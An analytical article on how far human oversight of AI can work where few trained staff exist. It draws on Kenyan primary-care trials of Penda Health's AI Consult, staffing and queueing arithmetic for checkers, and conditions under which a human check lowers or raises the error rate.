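# Human oversight of AI where few trained people can check its outputs

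## What human oversight requires and what is missing where staff are few

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person supervise a system, with the power to correct or stop it, so that its mistakes do less harm. Laws and ethical guidelines call for it wherever an error could injure people or deprive them of their rights, including in medicine, welfare offices and armed forces. Most of them assume that a suitable supervisor is available. For oversight, a low-resource setting is a place with too few people trained to do the task or to check it, even if it has enough money and equipment.

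Clinical officers in Kenya are mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, and they often see patients with no senior colleague to consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that gave 52 of 103 clinical officers advice from a language model, which is software that generates text and is built from very large amounts of writing. Suppose a clinical officer with such software, working on the edge of Nairobi, sees a man in his forties with numb feet and weeks of tiredness. She types her notes into the electronic record, and the model returns a diagnosis she last met in a lecture and a drug she has never prescribed. On paper she is in charge whether she follows the advice or ignores it, but nobody else in the building knows the condition any better than she does.

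The officer is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Human in command is broader and means that people control the system's activity as a whole, including when and how to use it and whether to use it at all. In the Kenyan case, the company running the clinics or a ministry would have that control. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines set out all three terms, which people have since used more loosely. The guidelines linked the human on the loop to the design of a system and the monitoring of its operation, whereas *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* also includes cases where staff review selected actions shortly after they happen. Such later review is adequate for an appointment letter but less suitable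 for an injection.

### Four conditions for a working check

These terms describe a person's position, but not whether the person can do any good there. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and propose four requirements for an overseer to achieve it. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and pick an action that would reduce it. She needs the self-control to choose that action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the job. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) largely accepts this list and adds that designers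 can influence the intentions too, by making overseeing motivating and satisfying.

All of this assumes that there is an overseer. It also groups a lack of skill and a lack of tests under "epistemic access", though the two need different remedies. A different breakdown is more useful for places with few staff. A check works if a checker (the person responsible for judging the output and acting on that judgement) is present, can tell whether the output is right, has time and some independent evidence, and has the authority and means to act. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* sets out much the same requirements for clinicians and sensibly adds that they should be able to carry on safely when the system is down.

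Any one of these requirements can be unmet while the others are met. Kenya, for example, has radiologists with the skill to judge an AI reading of a chest X-ray and the authority to overrule it, but most are not present where most Kenyans live. According to *Programmes for pathology*, 74% of Kenyans live in rural areas, while 76% of the radiologists work in urban ones. The absence of an expert does not always mean that a post is vacant. Ajayi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*, reviewed policy documents from Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Nigeria. They found that all four countries require specialists at first referral hospitals, which serve roughly 100,000 to 500,000 people each, but not below that level, so a clinic can have every post filled and still have no specialist.

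The officer in Nairobi shows the failure of judgement. She is present and may override the software, but even with an hour to spare she could not say whether the diagnosis was right. However, Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of oversight, and a clinical officer knows plenty that the software does not. She may well notice advice that overlooks a pregnancy or recommends a drug that her clinic never has in stock, but she is less likely to recognise that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

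Even a fully qualified physician's check can fail for lack of time or evidence. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, with or without the software. Blood tests can settle whether a patient has type 2 diabetes, but of the patients classed as at risk, staff tested only 74 of 1,447 in the group with AI and 92 of 1,578 in the group without, or between 5% and 6%. Some of those tests could perhaps wait, but until somebody does them, there is no result to correct the clinician or the software. The two are also not independent, because the software works from the officer's own notes. If she forgot to ask the man with numb feet how much he drinks, her omission carries over into the advice, so agreement between the two proves very little. A laboratory result or a colleague's own examination would provide evidence that does not depend on her notes.

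Overseers lack real authority or means when they have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an organisation that ignores what they do by default. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to the European law for healthcare facilities, tells facilities to give overseers both the authority and the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. Poor clinics can have a similar problem even when overseers have both. The officer may rightly doubt the diagnosis and want a specialist to see the patient, but if the patient cannot afford the journey to the district hospital, she cannot get the error corrected.

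A check needs all four conditions at once. If each held in nine cases out of ten, and they failed independently, all four would hold in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Failures probably cluster, though, since an understaffed clinic tends to be short of time and of tests on the same day. If they overlapped completely, all four would hold in 90% of cases. The figure for a real clinic would most likely lie between the two, but nine in ten is a generous assumption for most of the places described here.

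### Who receives the output

Which of these conditions are met depends largely on who receives the AI's output. The simplest case is an AI that assists an expert. A radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on an image would have read the image anyway, can disagree with the software based on her own reading, and can order the next test. Patients seem to expect this arrangement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for the endoscopist, who is already there to perform the procedure, to oversee the AI.

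The Kenyan officer is in a different situation, where AI advises a less trained worker in place of an absent expert. In another, the output goes straight to the public with nobody qualified nearby. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for South African healthcare* (Pillay, 2025), a medical student's literature review, describes a mobile app with an AI chatbot that was introduced in Mpumalanga Province during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app took people through their symptoms and directed them to a course of action. The person best placed to question the advice on the spot was the sick user. It would be a stretch to call that user a human in the loop, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* explicitly reserves "human" in that phrase for health system staff, as distinct from patients.

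Suppose a rule requires a qualified person to review every output before it takes effect. This changes little for the radiologist, because she already does this work, and when she rejects an output the patient still gets a specialist's opinion. For the clinical officer, the effect depends on what "qualified" means. If it means able to do the task unaided, she does not qualify, and the rule keeps the software out of the clinics that have most use for it. If it means licensed to treat patients, she qualifies and the clinic complies with the rule, but she cannot catch the errors that only a specialist would recognize. Neither reading gives her patients the protection that the rule gives patients in a hospital with a radiologist. The rule works even less well for the chatbot, because it either forbids the chatbot or forces the authorities to pretend that users are checking its outputs.

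Blocking an output under this rule can also do harm, though it does almost none in the hospital the rule was written for, where a specialist decides instead. In the clinic, the officer has to decide without help, and a person who has lost the chatbot may decide alone or see nobody. Whether that is better or worse than unchecked advice depends on how good the advice is, which has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the principle that humans should decide.

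Sterz and colleagues report that critics of oversight see an irony in organisations bringing in AI to improve on human decisions and then appointing the same humans to catch its mistakes. This is awkward but workable when an expert is present. With the clinical officer, the arrangement consists almost entirely of asking her to check software that was installed because she lacked the knowledge herself.

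Poor countries still need checks on AI, and if anything need them more. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the material used to build language models comes largely from high-income health systems, so the models may be poorly suited to local diseases, record-keeping and supplies. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews with 21 AI researchers and innovators in 13 countries, who described human oversight as indispensable, partly for this reason, but said local expertise for it was thin. The burden could move from the clinic to a regulator that approves and monitors systems, which amounts to human in command, but the interviewees found regulators and ethics committees short of technical knowledge too. "Innovators are at kilometer ten, and the regulators are just starting to run," said a participant from Kenya. The interviewees build AI, and some have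 products awaiting approval, so some of this criticism may reflect impatience. They probably know more about the state of regulation than about what happens in a consulting room.

### The size of the shortage

Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD have 3.9, or thirteen times as many. For Kenya, Ajayi and colleagues report 2.61 doctors and 5.18 clinical officers per 10,000 people. That is about two clinical officers for every doctor, which is why the case of the officer and her software is ordinary.

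The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, projects a global shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, against a current workforce of more than 70 million. That is more than the 10 million it estimated in 2022, but less than the 18 million projected in its 2016 strategy. *Examining the supply and need of health workforce in Ethiopia* puts the African region's share at 6.1 million. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that the world needs another 7.1 million doctors and 23.9 million nurses and midwives. The two totals do not conflict, because WHO projects a gap for 2030, while Knight and colleagues compare the 2023 workforce with the minimum needed to score 80 out of 100 on an index of health coverage. They also find that sub-Saharan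 Africa has the lowest density of every kind of health worker except community health workers, who typically have the shortest training and are the sort of people to whom a ministry might give an AI adviser.

Specialists are scarcer by another order of magnitude. The European Union averages 127 radiologists per million inhabitants, according to *Characteristics and Distribution of Radiologists in Saudi Arabia*, while Ghana has 1.7 and several other sub-Saharan countries have fewer than one. South Africa, one of the better supplied countries on the continent, has about 11, according to Pillay. *An audit of licenced radiological equipment and personnel in Botswana* counted 15 radiologists nationwide, four of them in the public sector. With so few radiologists, images often get no expert reading. *Radiologist workforce challenges and the burden of image interpretation in Ghana* notes that most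 radiographs in South Africa go unreported. If an AI read such images, there would often be no radiologist's reading to compare with its own.

A shortage of people to check AI outputs can come from a lack of funded posts rather than a lack of training. *Health Workers in Sub‐Saharan Africa* (Pieterse, 2025) describes countries that have critical shortages of health workers and high unemployment among qualified ones at the same time, because governments cannot or will not pay for the posts. Some of the people who could check an AI system in those countries are already qualified, so training more would not solve the problem.

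Wealthy countries also have staff shortages in particular services. In Australia, reports on emergency X-rays can come more than four hours late. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* reports that Britain's clinical radiology workforce is growing by 3% a year, while demand for diagnostic work is growing by more than 5%. If both rates held for ten years, each radiologist would have about a fifth more work than today. Only 34% of Britain's clinical directors felt that they had enough interventional radiologists, who carry out procedures guided by imaging, for safe and effective care, so the other directors' hospitals are low-resource settings for that service.

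## How many checkers a deployment needs

Whether a shortage of staff defeats human oversight depends on how much checking the AI creates. One radiologist may be plenty for software that produces ten outputs a day, while fifty may be too few for a national screening programme. A planner can estimate the number from four quantities:

checkers needed = (outputs per day × minutes per check) ÷ (minutes available per checker × planned utilisation)

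The number of checkers a deployment needs is the work that arrives each day divided by the work one checker can take on. Health planners already use this kind of arithmetic for other duties. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition* applies a standard time to each part of a health worker's workload. Naito (2026) gives the matching condition for AI in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on fields such as patent examination. Review can be substantive only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, stays within the reviewer time available.

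The number of outputs per day comes from the system's log, and the choice of unit greatly affects the count. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a language model that reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda recorded over 1,000 visits a day but more than 8,000 calls to the model, because the software runs whenever a clinician finishes an important field of the record. Checking every output there would take about eight times as much work as doing one check per visit.

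Minutes per check cover the time from opening the case to recording a decision, including any work to deal with a wrong output. The planner needs the mean, because a median barely reflects the few long cases that can take up an afternoon. Timing only the approvals would also give too low a figure, because overruling the AI can take longer. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI rates it as highly suspicious. To overrule the software, the doctor has to write up the reasons, justify forgoing a biopsy and reassure the patient.

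Minutes available are what remains of the checker's day after her own patients, meetings and other duties. A diary kept for a couple of weeks is a better guide to this figure than her contract. Planned utilisation is the share of those minutes that the planner chooses to fill with checks. The planner can later find the real share from the log.

### An invented example

In an invented example, twenty clinics produce 600 AI-assisted consultations a day, one check covers all the advice in a consultation, and a physician has 360 minutes a day for checking. At 3 minutes per check, she covers 120 consultations, a fifth of the total. If she had to check all 600 alone, she would have 36 seconds for each. Checking them all at 3 minutes each takes 1,800 minutes, which is the work of 5 physicians with no slack. At 80% utilisation, each physician contributes 288 minutes, so the deployment needs 6.25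 physicians, or 7 in practice.

If the clinics open every day of the year and each physician works 220 days, the network must employ 12 physicians to keep seven on duty. At sub-Saharan Africa's average of 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, 12 is the whole supply for 40,000 people. In the 1,800 minutes it takes to check 600 consultations, these physicians could instead hold roughly 160 of their own at 11 minutes each, the median length in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. A ministry would have to believe that the checking does more good.

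### How long a check takes

The three-minute figure is a guess, and few measurements exist to replace it. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, found that studies seldom measure how much work it takes to edit the drafts. In simulations, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each one. The effort can be worthwhile, since human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

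Just reading the output is much quicker. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates, from word counts and reading speed, that reading 248 AI-written notes takes 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. The doctors in that study added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of zero. Much of their work was evidently adding what the software had left out, which a checker who was not in the room could hardly do.

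Working through a whole case takes far longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis with AI, clinicians took a mean of 631 seconds per case when the AI gave its opinion first and 688 when it gave its opinion second. That is closer to redoing the task than to checking it, but a serious check of a difficult diagnosis may require it. These times lead to very different staffing for the invented network.

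| What the checker does | Time per case | Checkers for 600 cases a day at 80% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the note (*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*) | 45 seconds, estimated | 2 |
| Makes the check assumed in the example | 3 minutes | 7 |
| Edits the draft note (*For the record*) | 4.5 minutes, in simulation | 10 |
| Works through the diagnosis with AI (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 631 to 688 seconds | 22 to 24 |

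Vendors and hospitals often expect AI to save more time than checking its output takes. The evidence for this is decent for written notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted review and editing, and found that documentation time fell overall, although the results varied widely and their pattern suggests that some studies that found no savings were never published. Results for replies to patients are less promising. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the AI's draft for 58% of messages, and the extra reading cancelled the time they saved in writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent savings in live pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft they sent. Any savings go to people who would otherwise have written the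 text. A physician brought in to check a clinical officer's consultations would not have written anything, so all of her checking is additional work.

The front-line worker may need more time too. At Penda, Korom and colleagues found that the median attending time was 16.43 minutes for clinicians with the software and 13.01 minutes for those without it. If the means differed by as much, 1,000 visits a day would take clinicians an extra 57 hours in total. Physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, so the extra time was probably not wasted. OpenAI, which supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues later found no difference in consultation time, so a planner should measure consultation time locally before relying on either result.

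### Why checkers need slack

Cases do not arrive evenly, which is the reason to plan for less than full utilisation. A checker who has cleared her list may sit idle for ten minutes, and she cannot get those minutes back when four cases arrive together. For a single checker, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of checks she can complete in an hour, and the arrival rate is the number of cases that reach her in an hour. Time in the system includes both the wait and the check itself. At 3 minutes per check, her service rate is 20 an hour. If 16 cases arrive per hour, the mean time in the system is 15 minutes, including 12 minutes of waiting. If 19 arrive, the mean is an hour, so a 19% increase in arrivals quadruples the mean time. If 20 or more arrive, the backlog grows without limit.

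The formula holds for one checker who takes cases in order of arrival. It also requires that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that nobody gives up waiting, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which short checks are common and long ones rare. If the checker started each morning with an empty list, waits at 19 arrivals would average less than an hour, because the formula gives a long-run average that such a queue takes days to reach. But a real clinic has a morning rush, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

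Checking times need not be exponential. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a check begins:

mean wait = [utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × mean checking time

c² is the variance of the checking times divided by the square of their mean. It equals 1 for exponential times, which gives the 12 minutes above. If 19 checks in 20 take 2 minutes and the other takes 22, the mean is still 3 minutes, but at 16 arrivals an hour a case spends about 22 minutes in the system on average. If every check took exactly 3 minutes, it would spend 9 minutes.

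Because of this effect, AI can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI cuts the mean human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some errors slip past the reviewer and come back as long repair jobs. The AI-assisted queue is slower than the manual one unless the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time. Above that level, the saving in average time outweighs the effect of more irregular task times. Understaffed services may well be above it, so AI is more likely to speed up their queues than a well-staffed office's, provided that reviewing and repairing together take less time than doing the work by hand.

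Both formulas also assume that the checker is available when a case arrives. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) describe CataractBot, which answered questions about cataract surgery for patients of an eye hospital in Bangalore, India. Patients received each answer within seconds, marked as unverified, and five doctors and two patient coordinators checked it afterwards. Over 24 weeks the software sent them 1,797 answers, or about 11 a day. At 3 minutes each, that is about half an hour of work a day shared among seven people, yet verification took a mean of 160 minutes. Once the experts had marked an answer as wrong, they typically sent a correction within two minutes, so almost all of the delay was in getting to the case. Some of it may only reflect questions sent in the evening, but the staff also had other hospital work. Seven people who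 check between other duties may respond more slowly than one person who only checks.

### What flagging buys and what it hides

A service with too few checkers will probably want to send them only the doubtful cases. If the software in the invented network flags 15% of the 600 daily consultations, one physician can check the resulting 90 cases in 270 minutes, at 75% utilisation. If 5% of the 600 outputs are wrong and the flags catch 60% of those, 18 of the 30 wrong outputs reach the physician and 12 go unchecked each day.

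This is still much better than choosing cases at random. If she spent all 360 minutes on 120 randomly chosen consultations, she would on average see 6 of the wrong outputs and miss 24. But the flags make the remaining errors hard to notice. She could catch all 18 flagged errors and report a perfect detection rate while 2% of outputs across the network were still wrong. Finding the others takes a sample audit, in which experts review a random share of all outputs. Even if she used her spare 90 minutes each day to read 30 unflagged cases, she would find fewer than one error a day on average.

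Penda's experience suggests that flagging 15% of cases is optimistic, although the software there flags problems in the clinician's work rather than in its own advice. In visits by clinicians who could see the alerts, the first alert was red, the most serious level, 45% of the time at the start of the study and 35% by the end. In the invented network, 35% would mean 210 cases a day and three physicians at 80% utilisation. Reviewing only the visits that still had a red alert when they finished, a share that fell to 20% by the end of the study, would take one physician's entire 360 minutes.

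The number of alerts also depends on how many the staff will tolerate. Early versions of Penda's software raised red alerts whenever parts of a patient's history were missing. These were reasonable to ask about, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too drastically, so the team chose a more lenient threshold. A drop in alerts can therefore mean either that there are fewer problems or that the threshold has become more lenient.

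Even when the software's final result for a diagnosis was green, meaning no concerns, the physicians who rated the records found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. These rates are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether there was an error. Producing them took 108 physicians, who rated 5,666 visits, about as many as Penda sees in six days.

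### How overload shows itself

An overloaded checker can keep up by taking less time over each case. The invented example leaves 36 seconds per case, but just reading an average emergency note takes 45, and judging whether it is right takes longer. The best evidence of the effects of rushing comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

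Hurried checking can turn into approval by habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) have to approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. In a log, this would probably appear as long runs of approvals a few seconds apart, with almost no rejections.

Other cases get no check. The experts behind CataractBot left 25.14% of answers to logistical questions unverified, compared with 1.26% of answers to medical ones. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this mainly to a surge of logistical questions on the day before surgery, when patients kept asking about their schedule. The staff's priorities look sensible, since a missed reply about an appointment seldom injures anyone, but they skipped the most answers on the day when demand was highest.

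Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer would also skip more drafts under pressure. In their model, she examines a draft only if its apparent risk of error exceeds the value of her time divided by the product of her skill at finding errors and the damage an error would do. When the queue is long, each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so her time becomes more valuable and the threshold rises. In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common, and the threshold rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. This is theory with assumed numbers, but it gives a reason to doubt that training reviewers or urging them to check more would be enough to solve the problem, since the reviewer in the model is already doing her best for the queue as a whole.

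If an output needs approval before it can take effect, overloaded checkers must either check carelessly or delay care. A patient may accept a 15-minute wait for the checker after an 11-minute consultation, but one who faces an hour's wait and a long walk home may leave without treatment. Managers will hear about that delay, whereas poor checking goes unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation" can be present long before any particular failure gets through.

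The number of errors found is a poor sign of whether a deployment has too few checkers. Suppose the invented network grows to 1,200 consultations a day while its one physician still checks 120 at random. She still finds about 6 errors a day, but the number she misses rises from 24 to 54. The share of outputs that receive a full check is a better sign, since it drops from 20% to 10%.

Hiring more checkers only delays overload if the load keeps growing at a compound rate. Naito calculates that with 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. He excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients limits the number of outputs and hiring may keep pace. A public chatbot has no such limit, so its operator may have to cap the number of answers that go to a checker.

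## Whether the checker can tell a wrong output from a right one

A checker with plenty of time can still make matters worse by replacing a right output with a wrong one. She can also let a wrong output through. Whether her check helps depends on how often she makes each error and how often the AI is wrong.

### When a check helps

Call the AI's error rate e, the checker's detection rate h and her false override rate f. Suppose that a system is wrong 5% of the time and that the checker recognises 60% of its wrong outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and she corrects 30 of them and misses 20. If she also rejects 2% of the 950 right outputs, she adds 19 new errors, so 39 of the final decisions are wrong. In general, if she corrects every error she detects and every false override creates an error:

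residual error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds. Without her the error rate would be e, so the check helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, meaning that eh is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

f ÷ h < e ÷ (1 − e)

For an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.053, so a checker who catches 60% of the errors must reject fewer than 3.2% of the right outputs to lower the overall error rate. If she rejects 2% of them, the residual error is 3.9%. If she rejects 10%, she adds 95 errors per 1,000 outputs and the residual error is 11.5%, more than twice the rate with no check, even though she still catches 60% of the AI's errors.

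The condition also means that more than half of the outputs she overrides must be wrong. A hospital can test this with fairly little work, because its log lists the overrides and an expert can review a sample of them without reading the far larger number of outputs that the checker accepted. To learn the residual error, the hospital would also need to audit a sample of the accepted outputs.

The more accurate an AI is, the better its checker must be, because she has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change. The table shows how a checker who catches 60% of errors performs as the AI improves.

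| AI error rate | False override rate at which the check stops helping | Residual error if she wrongly rejects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The same checker halves the number of errors from the worst system but more than doubles the number from the best. With the best system, she would do harm even if she caught every error, because wrongly rejecting 2% of the right outputs adds more errors than the AI makes. Her detection rate may also fall as the AI improves, since developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

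A checker who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more right outputs. If extra suspicion raises her detection rate from 60% to 80% and her false override rate from 2% to 8%, then with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the error rate after checking rises from 3.9% to 8.6%. The extra suspicion lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than 23% of the time. Telling checkers to be vigilant can therefore increase errors when the AI is usually right, unless they also learn to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

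### Looser assumptions

Both assumptions behind the formula are too simple for a clinic. A checker may recognise that an output is wrong without knowing what is right. The clinical officer who sees the man with numb feet might correctly doubt the software's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. On the other hand, a false override often does no harm, because a patient may do equally well on either of two drugs. If c is the share of detected errors that she puts right, and d is the share of false overrides that really create an error, the condition becomes:

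f ÷ h < (c ÷ d) × e ÷ (1 − e)

These shares can change whether the check helps. In the example with 2% false overrides, the residual error rises from 3.9% to 5.4% if she corrects only half of the errors she detects, so the check no longer helps. In the example with 10%, the residual error falls from 11.5% to 3.9% if only a fifth of her false overrides do damage, and the check then reduces errors. The value of c probably depends most on whether she can refer the patient to someone who knows the answer.

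Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a false override, a checker who caught 60% of errors could reject almost a third of the right outputs of an AI with a 5% error rate and still do more good than harm. This is a fair argument for cautious checking where a missed error could kill and a false override only means a second blood test. The argument is much weaker where the output is a warning, because overriding a correct warning may kill the patient.

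The formula compares a checked AI with an unchecked one, but a ministry would also want to know how well the officer does alone. If she overrode the software whenever she disagreed with it, the final decisions would be her own. To benefit from the software, she has to recognise when she is wrong. This is hard, and over-reliance and training can both affect how well she does it.

### Penda Health's first study

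Much of the evidence on how staff without a physician nearby judge AI advice comes from Penda Health. Its software, AI Consult, checks the clinical officer's entries, and she then judges its advice. She can ignore a yellow alert, which marks a lesser concern. She has to acknowledge a red alert before she can continue, but she may still leave her plan unchanged. Penda's results therefore show how well staff tell good advice from bad when they already have a plan. Most rules on human oversight expect staff to catch the mistakes of an AI that acts first, and Penda's results do not show how often they would.

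Korom and colleagues studied the software in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it, and the study compared 57 clinicians who had access with 49 who did not. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The physicians who rated a sample of the records did not know which group each visit belonged to.

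In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The diagnostic reduction amounts to one fewer error for every 18 visits, which implies that the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the software.

Installing the software alone achieved much less. In February, when staff had received some training but little follow-up, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and either could have been due to chance. At the start, the final alert was still red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, which suggests that clinicians who could see the alerts often ignored them. Penda then began coaching. It chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the software and told each clinician how often she left alerts unresolved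 and how she ranked among her peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the software and stayed at 40% among the others. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, since Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds in the first month. Coaching also did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

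Penda's target was a flawed measure of judgement because it counted every unresolved red alert against the clinician, even if the alert was mistaken and she was right to dismiss it. She could improve her score by following more of the advice, whether it was good or bad. The drop to 20% therefore shows that clinicians complied more often, and the fall in errors suggests that complying was usually right, but neither result shows that they got better at spotting bad advice.

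OpenAI's role in the study also calls for some caution. The company paid for the study, employed seven of its 18 authors and selected the physicians who rated the records. The raters did not know which group each record came from, which should have prevented favouritism. A more serious problem is that they judged care from written notes, and the software prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters in the group with the software and 490 in the group without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in record-keeping rather than care. When an OpenAI model rated the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the group with the software, whereas the physicians found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may have arisen because a language model had also assessed the notes during the visits.

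In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with the software and 4.3% of those seen without it said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and fewer than four in ten patients answered the call.

Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports, and reviewers found no case in which the software's advice had created a new danger. In three cases from the group with the software, its alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm if somebody had seen and followed them. In one of them, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had repeatedly recommended oxygen. This was early on, when red alerts did not display reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In three other cases the software failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received an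 unsuitable drug. To catch that kind of failure, an officer would have to notice that advice was missing, which is harder than judging a recommendation on the screen.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested nearly the same software more rigorously between April and July 2025. They randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer could hardly switch between working with and without the software. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing the software, but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

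The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the software and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. An odds ratio below 1 favours the software, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The odds ratio is adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, which matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The clinic called Pipeline, for example, contributed 585 patients to the group without the software and 90 to the group with it. Since the interval includes 1, the trial does not establish that the software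 helped or harmed patients. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial was too small to show more. It had enough patients to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but expecting so large a drop was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, so even much better clinical reasoning may change few outcomes.

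The written records did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them and found that, with the software, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Agweyu and colleagues plausibly interpret this as better reasoning, but the software let officers copy its suggestions into their notes, so a record could improve without the officer understanding why. More specific measures of care changed less. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the prescribing of malaria drugs or the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

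Fourteen patients in the group with the software and 17 in the group without it went to hospital or died, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. The trial's abstract calls the software safe, but its discussion warns that finding no difference does not prove equal safety. The warning is sounder, because when an event happens to none of n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For the 4,693 patients analysed in the group with the software, that is about 6 in 10,000. Across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles in a year, that rate would mean roughly 250 serious harms. Nothing suggests that the real number is close to that, but a trial of this size could not rule it out.

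### What officers did with good and bad advice

The trial's most useful evidence on oversight is its review of 1,000 red alerts. The expert panel rated the advice in each alert, recorded how far the officer had followed it and judged whether her response was justified. About 92% of the advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% was neutral, and 4.2% was to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

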